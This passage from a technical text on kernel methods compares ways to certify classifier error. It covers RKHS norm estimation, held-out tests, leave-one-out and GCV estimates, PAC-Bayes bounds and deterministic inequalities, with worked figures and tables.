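*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the norm from noise-free measurements of f, without using random functions. The method computes s on finer and finer grids and extrapolates to a grid with no gaps. It adds to the earlier plot of s against n a theory of how the curve should level off. For example, if s is 90, 95 and 97.5 as the grid spacing halves, each increase is half the last. If that continues, s will approach 100, which gives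 a norm of 10.

The extrapolation requires f to be smoother than membership in the RKHS demands, which means a smoothness index θ above 1. For kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order τ, Wenzel and colleagues prove that θ determines how quickly the unseen part r shrinks. If h is the largest distance from any setting to the nearest grid point and θ is at most 2, then for every θ′ between 1 and θ,

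‖r‖ ≤ C h^((θ′−1)τ).

The constant C is unknown, so it and the exponent are estimated from the data. One procedure fits a curve to s and takes the curve's limit. The other fits the changes between successive interpolants and sums all future changes as a geometric series, which should give an upper bound.

The table shows the results for sin(2πx), whose norm they could calculate exactly.

| Kernel | True norm | Estimate | Estimated upper limit |
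|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 4.49880 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 |
| Next smoother Matérn | 21.192 | 21.190 | 21.288 |
| Second smoother Matérn | 64.689 | 64.734 | 65.031 |

These estimates are very accurate, and the other functions with known norms gave similar results. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second procedure always gave an upper limit, but the first row is a small exception. A user could add a small margin to cover an error of that size, but a narrow peak hidden between grid points could exceed any margin. Wenzel and colleagues say that the theory is exact only in the limit and that applying it to a finite grid is partly heuristic.

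In one example, they estimated a norm of 46 for the controller of a chemical reactor. They then fitted an interpolant to 50 random points, and the resulting error bound held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid. This is a weak test of the estimate. The error bound allows for the worst function of a given norm, so it might have held even if the estimate were well below the true norm.

The method suits problems where a simulator or a slow but trusted program can evaluate f anywhere. It does not yet handle noise, the Gaussian kernel or more than a few input dimensions. It also cannot help SafeOpt choose its first trials on a real machine, because measuring a full grid would mean trying unsafe settings.

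### A classifier with an assumed target norm

A promise about a classifier's error can depend on B in the same way if someone makes it before the labels exist. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound from the previous section is 0.09 for B = 2.5 and 0.24 for B = 10. Someone who assumes 2.5 when the truth is 10 would promise an error below 9% when the theorem guarantees only that it is below 24%. Choosing a large B to be safe quickly makes the promise useless, since B = 20 gives 0.44 and B = 50 gives more than 1.

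The methods for estimating B do not transfer well to this problem. A generator of random sums of bumps would very rarely produce a ±1 rule, and if the classes touch, the rule is not smooth enough to belong to the RKHS. Wrong labels would also inflate s and any estimate based on it.

We can usually wait for the labels before certifying a classifier, and the certificate based on s then needs no bound on ‖f*‖. SafeOpt needs one because its band must hold at every untested setting, including the one it tries next. A classifier's 0-1 error is an average over the distribution that produced the sample, so a narrow region that the sample missed can add only a little to it, however large r is there.

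Anyone who must give a figure before the labels arrive should therefore state it as conditional on B, name the kernel and bandwidth, and explain where B came from. If B came from simulated functions, they should also give the number of bumps and the range of their coefficients, since those choices are the actual assumption. Once the labels arrive, the computed s should replace B².

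## Choosing between a norm bound, a held-out test and other estimates

Once labels are available, we can also bound a classifier's error without using a kernel. We keep m labelled examples out of training, run the finished classifier on them and count its mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

0-1 error ≤ (share of mistakes on the held-out examples) + √(ln(1/δ)/2m).

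For 20 mistakes on 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.020 + 0.039 = 0.059. With s held at 100, the clipped-loss norm bound needs about 168,000 training examples to give the same guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when mistakes are rare, so the real difference is larger. With an exact binomial calculation, the held-out bound is the error rate at which 20 or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only 5%. That rate is about 0.029, and the norm bound needs about 690,000 examples to match it. At n = 10,000 the norm bound is 0.24, and a held-out test of 11 examples with no mistakes gives the same guarantee.

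The held-out test requires no assumptions about the kernel, the norm or the label noise, but the held-out examples must be independent draws from P that were not used to train or choose the classifier. If someone picks the best of 20 classifiers on the same 1,000 examples, a union bound raises the 0.039 to 0.055. Holding out these examples leaves 1,000 fewer labels for training.

### What the norm bound offers in return

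The norm bound requires no held-out data, but it is weakest on small samples, where that would be most useful. A function that fits ±1 labels has norm at least 1, so with 50 examples even the tighter form of the bound is at least 0.46. Holding out 10 of the 50 gives a bound of 0.26 if the classifier gets all 10 right.

We can also test on every example without setting any aside. The Cholesky factorisation already gives the prediction for each example from the earlier ones, so we can count the mistakes, M. Raginsky and Recht mention the standard way to use this count, online-to-batch conversion. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the successive interpolants is at most M/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). If s = 100 and n = 10,000, M is at most 100 and the bound is at most 0.022. This bound applies to a classifier that picks one of the successive interpolants at random for each prediction,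 not to the final interpolant.

A better reason to compute s is to help explain why a problem is hard. A test score gives only the number of mistakes, while the largest increases in s can be traced to particular examples, such as two close examples with opposite labels, one of which may be mislabelled.

We can also compute the norm bound before training. For a wide network, this can save a lot of computation, since we can compare several labellings or kernels without training a network for each. It saves none for a kernel method, because computing s already gives the coefficients of the interpolant.

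### Leave-one-out errors from one factorisation

Leave-one-out cross-validation, the test behind the earlier SVM bound, normally requires training n times. For kernel regression we can get all n results from a single fit. Let α = (K + λI)⁻¹y be the coefficients of kernel ridge regression, and let f₋ᵢ be the function trained without example i. Then

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = αᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

and setting λ = 0 gives the result for the interpolant.

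We can see why by replacing the label yᵢ with the prediction f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) and training on all n examples. This gives f₋ᵢ again, with an i-th coefficient of zero, because f₋ᵢ already fits the new label exactly. Changing the label back to yᵢ moves that coefficient from zero to αᵢ, so αᵢ equals the change in the label, yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), times [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

For two inputs with similarity 0.9 and opposite labels, the coefficients have size 10 and the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are 5.26. Dividing the first by the second gives a leave-one-out error of 1.9, the same value we found earlier by predicting one label from the other. Example i counts as a leave-one-out mistake whenever yᵢαᵢ is at least as large as the i-th diagonal entry. Computing the diagonal takes about as long as factorising K.

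The share of leave-one-out mistakes estimates the average error of classifiers trained on n − 1 examples. It can be accurate where the norm bound fails completely. For example, it is zero for the artificial kernel with s = 9,000, whose classifier makes no errors on new inputs. But it has no confidence level, and near-duplicates in the sample make it too low.

The same formula helps in choosing a kernel. *Predictive Approaches for Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes* proposes maximising the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the left-out labels. The chosen kernel's score is too optimistic to serve as an error estimate, because we chose the kernel for that score.

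Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each diagonal entry with their average:

GCV = (1/n) Σ αᵢ² / [(1/n) tr((K + λI)⁻¹)]².

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) divides the mean squared training error by the square of the average of λ/(λᵢ + λ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. In the earlier example with nine large eigenvalues and 1% of y along the others, GCV for the interpolant is 0.010. Every mistake has a squared error of at least 1, so the estimated 0-1 error is at most 1%, while the leading term of the norm bound is 0.64.

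### Predictions for real network kernels

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV on real data, using kernels built from the gradients of image-recognition networks. Some networks had random weights and others were pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. These kernels are good enough to matter in practice. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression with a pretrained ResNet-18 had an error of 6.7%, compared with 4.3% for fine-tuning the network.

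One study varied the sample size n and the ridge penalty, and measured how each estimate correlated with the squared error on test data. The norm-based estimate was ‖f‖/√n, and another estimate used only the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

| Data set and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 with random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
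| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm moved in the opposite direction to the test error on every data set. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the norm because it leaves out the training loss, which a norm bound for ridge regression must include. That omission doesn't explain the results for interpolants, which have no training loss. On Fashion-MNIST, ‖f‖/√n for the interpolant rose with n while the test error fell. So s grew faster than n, and a bound based on √(s/n) would have predicted that more data makes the classifier worse.

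GCV is still an estimate, not a guarantee. Wei and colleagues prove that it is close to the true squared error if the kernel matrix behaves like certain random matrices. Nobody can check this assumption directly because it involves the unknown distribution, but they found indirect evidence for it. With the ridge penalty λ as defined above, their bound on the gap between GCV and the true error is roughly of order √n/λ. At n = 10,000, the bound is informative only for penalties well above 100, even ignoring constants, so it gives no information about interpolants.

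A quantity related to s, yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, did prove useful for predicting how fast the error falls with more data. Combined with the growth of tr(K⁻¹)/n, it gives an estimate of the exponent of the learning curve. The estimates were within 0.03 of the measured exponents in all seven settings, if we read one printed value of 0.985 as 0.0985, which agrees with the 0.099 given elsewhere in the paper. For CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.066 with random weights (measured 0.059) and 0.181 after pretraining (measured 0.162).

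### The marginal likelihood and PAC-Bayes bounds

In Gaussian process regression, s is one term of a larger formula. If the labels were a noise-free draw from a Gaussian process with covariance matrix K, the logarithm of their probability density would be

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ ln det K − (n/2) ln 2π.

This is the log marginal likelihood. Rasmussen (2016), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes it as a combination of data fit and a complexity penalty, which are the first and second terms here. Multiplying the kernel by a large enough number makes s as small as we like, but it also raises ln det K, so the marginal likelihood does not keep increasing.

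For two inputs with similarity 0.9, ln det K is −1.66. The first two terms add up to 0.30 if the labels are equal and −9.2 if they are opposite, compared with −1 for unrelated inputs. Assigning two inputs a high similarity therefore raises this sum a little when their labels agree and lowers it a lot when they don't.

A high marginal likelihood does not bound the error, because it depends on an assumed prior. PAC-Bayes theorems use a prior too, but they hold even if the prior is wrong. We fix a distribution P₀ over functions before seeing the data, and afterwards choose any other distribution Q. The "Gibbs classifier" draws a new function from Q for each prediction. If e is its training error and E its true error, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

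e ln(e/E) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − E)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P₀) + ln((n + 1)/δ))/n.

KL(Q‖P₀) is the relative entropy, which measures how much Q differs from the prior. When e = 0, the left side is −ln(1 − E), which is about E, so the bound has no square root.

Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, used a Gaussian process as the prior. If Q is a Gaussian process with mean f = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·) and covariance matrix Σ at the training inputs, the relative entropy is

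½‖f‖² + ½[ln det(Σ⁻¹K) + tr(K⁻¹Σ) − n].

The squared RKHS norm appears again, along with a penalty for changing the covariance. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) quotes Seeger's remark in his later thesis that the log marginal likelihood involves a "similar trade-off". *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) points out that the theorem holds for any Q, so it also covers approximations to the Bayesian posterior, which is usually too hard to compute exactly.

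We can use this result to improve the norm bound. We give Q the prior's covariance and the mean cf, where f is the interpolant and c is a number we choose. The relative entropy is then c²s/2. The interpolant fits each training label with margin 1, so if k(x, x) = 1, e is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −c. With s = 100, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 2.7, this gives e = 0.0035 and a bound of 0.049 for the Gibbs classifier. Wherever f has the wrong sign, at least half the draws from Q do too, so the error of f is at most twice the Gibbs classifier's, which bounds it by about 0.10.

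This is less than half of the 0.24 from the uniform bound, and it needs no extra data or computation. It needs no list of radii either, because the theorem covers every Q and therefore every c. Lowering the bound to 0.059 takes about 19,000 examples instead of 168,000. The kernel must still be fixed in advance or come from a list.

Seeger tested the theorem on telling handwritten twos from threes, with δ = 0.01. A sparse Gaussian process classifier trained on 9,000 examples had a Gibbs test error of 1.2% and a bound of 5.0%. With 5,000 examples the figures were 2.1% and 6.7%. A competing bound, for classifiers that depend on only a few training examples, was 30% for a classifier with a test error of 0.3%.

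These bounds were very tight for their time, but a held-out test would have given a tighter one. With twelve mistakes on 1,000 unseen examples, the error is at most about 2.3% at the same confidence. Seeger also set data aside, using 2,000 separately drawn examples in each run to choose the kernel's parameters.

*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives a version of Seeger's bound that holds at all sample sizes at once, which suits someone who recomputes the certificate as data arrive.

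### The probability of the labels under the prior

A related bound uses only the signs of the functions. Let p(y) be the probability that a random function from the prior has the correct sign at every training input. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove that if we draw one function from the prior, conditioned on its fitting all the labels, then

−ln(1 − E) < (ln(1/p(y)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ))/(n − 1),

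where E is the 0-1 error of that function. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of the function, for all but a fraction δ of samples. The theorem assumes that the labels have no noise.

Close pairs with opposite labels increase ln(1/p(y)) far less than they increase s. For two inputs with opposite labels, raising the similarity from 0 to 0.99 raises s from 2 to 200, but ln(1/p(y)) only from 1.4 to 3.8. A function must be steep to output exactly +1 and −1 at nearly identical inputs, but it only has to cross zero between them to give opposite signs. If K is the identity matrix, every labelling has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With δ = γ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the bound based on p(y) is then 0.501, while the norm bound would exceed 2.

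The bound also follows the learning curve closely. When the labels are predicted in order, ln(1/p(y)) is the sum of −ln(probability given to the correct label) over the predictions. In Liang and Recht's identity, s is a similar sum, but each squared error is divided by d², which can be tiny. Valle-Pérez and Louis show that, under certain conditions, if the average error falls like n^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, the bound is eventually about 1/(1 − a) times the error, which is 1.7 times for a = 0.4.

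They tested the bound on 19 network architectures and five image data sets, each reduced to two classes. For each network, they used the Gaussian process that its outputs follow when the network is very wide and its weights are randomly initialized. The bound was non-vacuous and mostly ranked data sets and architectures correctly. It also rose as they corrupted more labels, and the learning-curve exponents it predicted correlated well with the measured ones.

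But these values are not certificates for the trained networks. The probability p(y) is an n-dimensional integral, and the approximation they used appears to have systematic errors. In addition, the theorem covers a random draw from the posterior, but they trained the networks with an ordinary optimiser. They cite evidence that the two behave similarly, but the bound cannot reflect the choice of optimiser. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a clearer failure, in which adding an "attack set" of wrongly labelled examples during training steers a network towards a solution that fits the original sample but predicts badly. The bound stays the same because the probability of the original labels does not change.

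### Separating geometry from probability

Every method so far assumes from the start that the examples are random draws. Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle. They propose to prove an inequality about two fixed data sets first and add probability only afterwards.

For kernels, let f̂ be the interpolant of the training sample, and consider m further examples. Their inequality is

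mean squared error of f̂ on the new examples ≤ D² × (increase in s when we add them).

D² is the largest mean squared value that a function of norm 1 can have at the new inputs if it is zero at every training input. To compute it, write K₁₁ for the kernel matrix of the training inputs, K₂₂ for that of the new inputs, and K₂₁ for the similarities between the two sets. Then D² is the largest eigenvalue of

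R = K₂₂ − K₂₁K₁₁⁻¹K₂₁ᵀ,

divided by m. (The paper computes D² from a different matrix, but its printed definition contains a slip. For one training input and one new input with similarity 0.9, it gives 0.075 instead of the correct 0.19.)

The proof is that s increases by exactly rᵀR⁻¹r, where r is the vector of prediction errors on the new examples, and this is at least ‖r‖² divided by the largest eigenvalue of R. With one new example, R is d², and the formula for the increase is Liang and Recht's identity.

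The norm bound does not require the new inputs to resemble the old ones statistically, and we can compute D² before they have labels. The increase in s, however, depends on the new labels. Without them, we have to assume that the target is noise-free and has norm at most B, in which case s increases by at most B² − s. For example, if s = 100, B = 11 and D² = 0.01, the mean squared error is at most 0.01 × (121 − 100) = 0.21, so at most 21% of the predictions are wrong. With B = 20, the bound on the mean squared error is 3, which gives no information about how many predictions are wrong.

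Assuming independent draws turns these inequalities into the expected-error bounds of Liang and Recht and of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Raginsky and Recht note that PAC-Bayes and Rademacher bounds do not fit this scheme, because the proofs of those bounds require randomness.

### Which method suits which purpose

None of the certificates and estimates in the table covers inputs from a changed distribution. A held-out test drawn from last year's data has the same weakness as a norm bound computed from the same data. The deterministic inequality does apply to changed inputs, but it assumes a limit on the target's norm. The remedy is to label examples from the new distribution and test on them.

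| Method | What it gives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Bound on the error of one classifier | Labels that nobody used for training or selection |
| Uniform norm bound | Bound for every function in the ball | Kernels and radii listed in advance |
| PAC-Bayes with a shifted prior | Tighter bound for an interpolant or SVM | Kernels listed in advance |
| Leave-one-out | Estimate of the 0-1 error | No near-duplicates in the sample |
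| GCV | Estimate of the squared error | A kernel matrix that behaves like a random one |
| Probability of the labels | Bound for a random function that fits the labels | Noise-free labels and an accurate value of p(y) |

To certify a single classifier, one should use a held-out test with the exact binomial limit. A thousand labels are usually enough, and the test works equally well for neural networks and kernel methods. For choosing a kernel or a ridge penalty, leave-one-out and GCV take less computation and use all the training data, but the final choice still needs a test on data that was not used to make it.

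If no labels can be spared for a held-out test, the PAC-Bayes calculation with a shifted prior is the best of these options for certifying the final kernel interpolant. If a randomised classifier is acceptable, counting the mistakes of the successive interpolants gives a much smaller error bound. The kernel complexity s is most useful for finding which labels make a problem hard, or for comparing kernels and labellings before training an expensive network.

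An outside auditor can recompute a norm or PAC-Bayes bound from the training data, but has to trust that the developers did not choose the kernel after seeing the labels. With a held-out test, the auditor has to trust that the test examples stayed out of training. Auditors who can collect and label their own examples avoid both problems.
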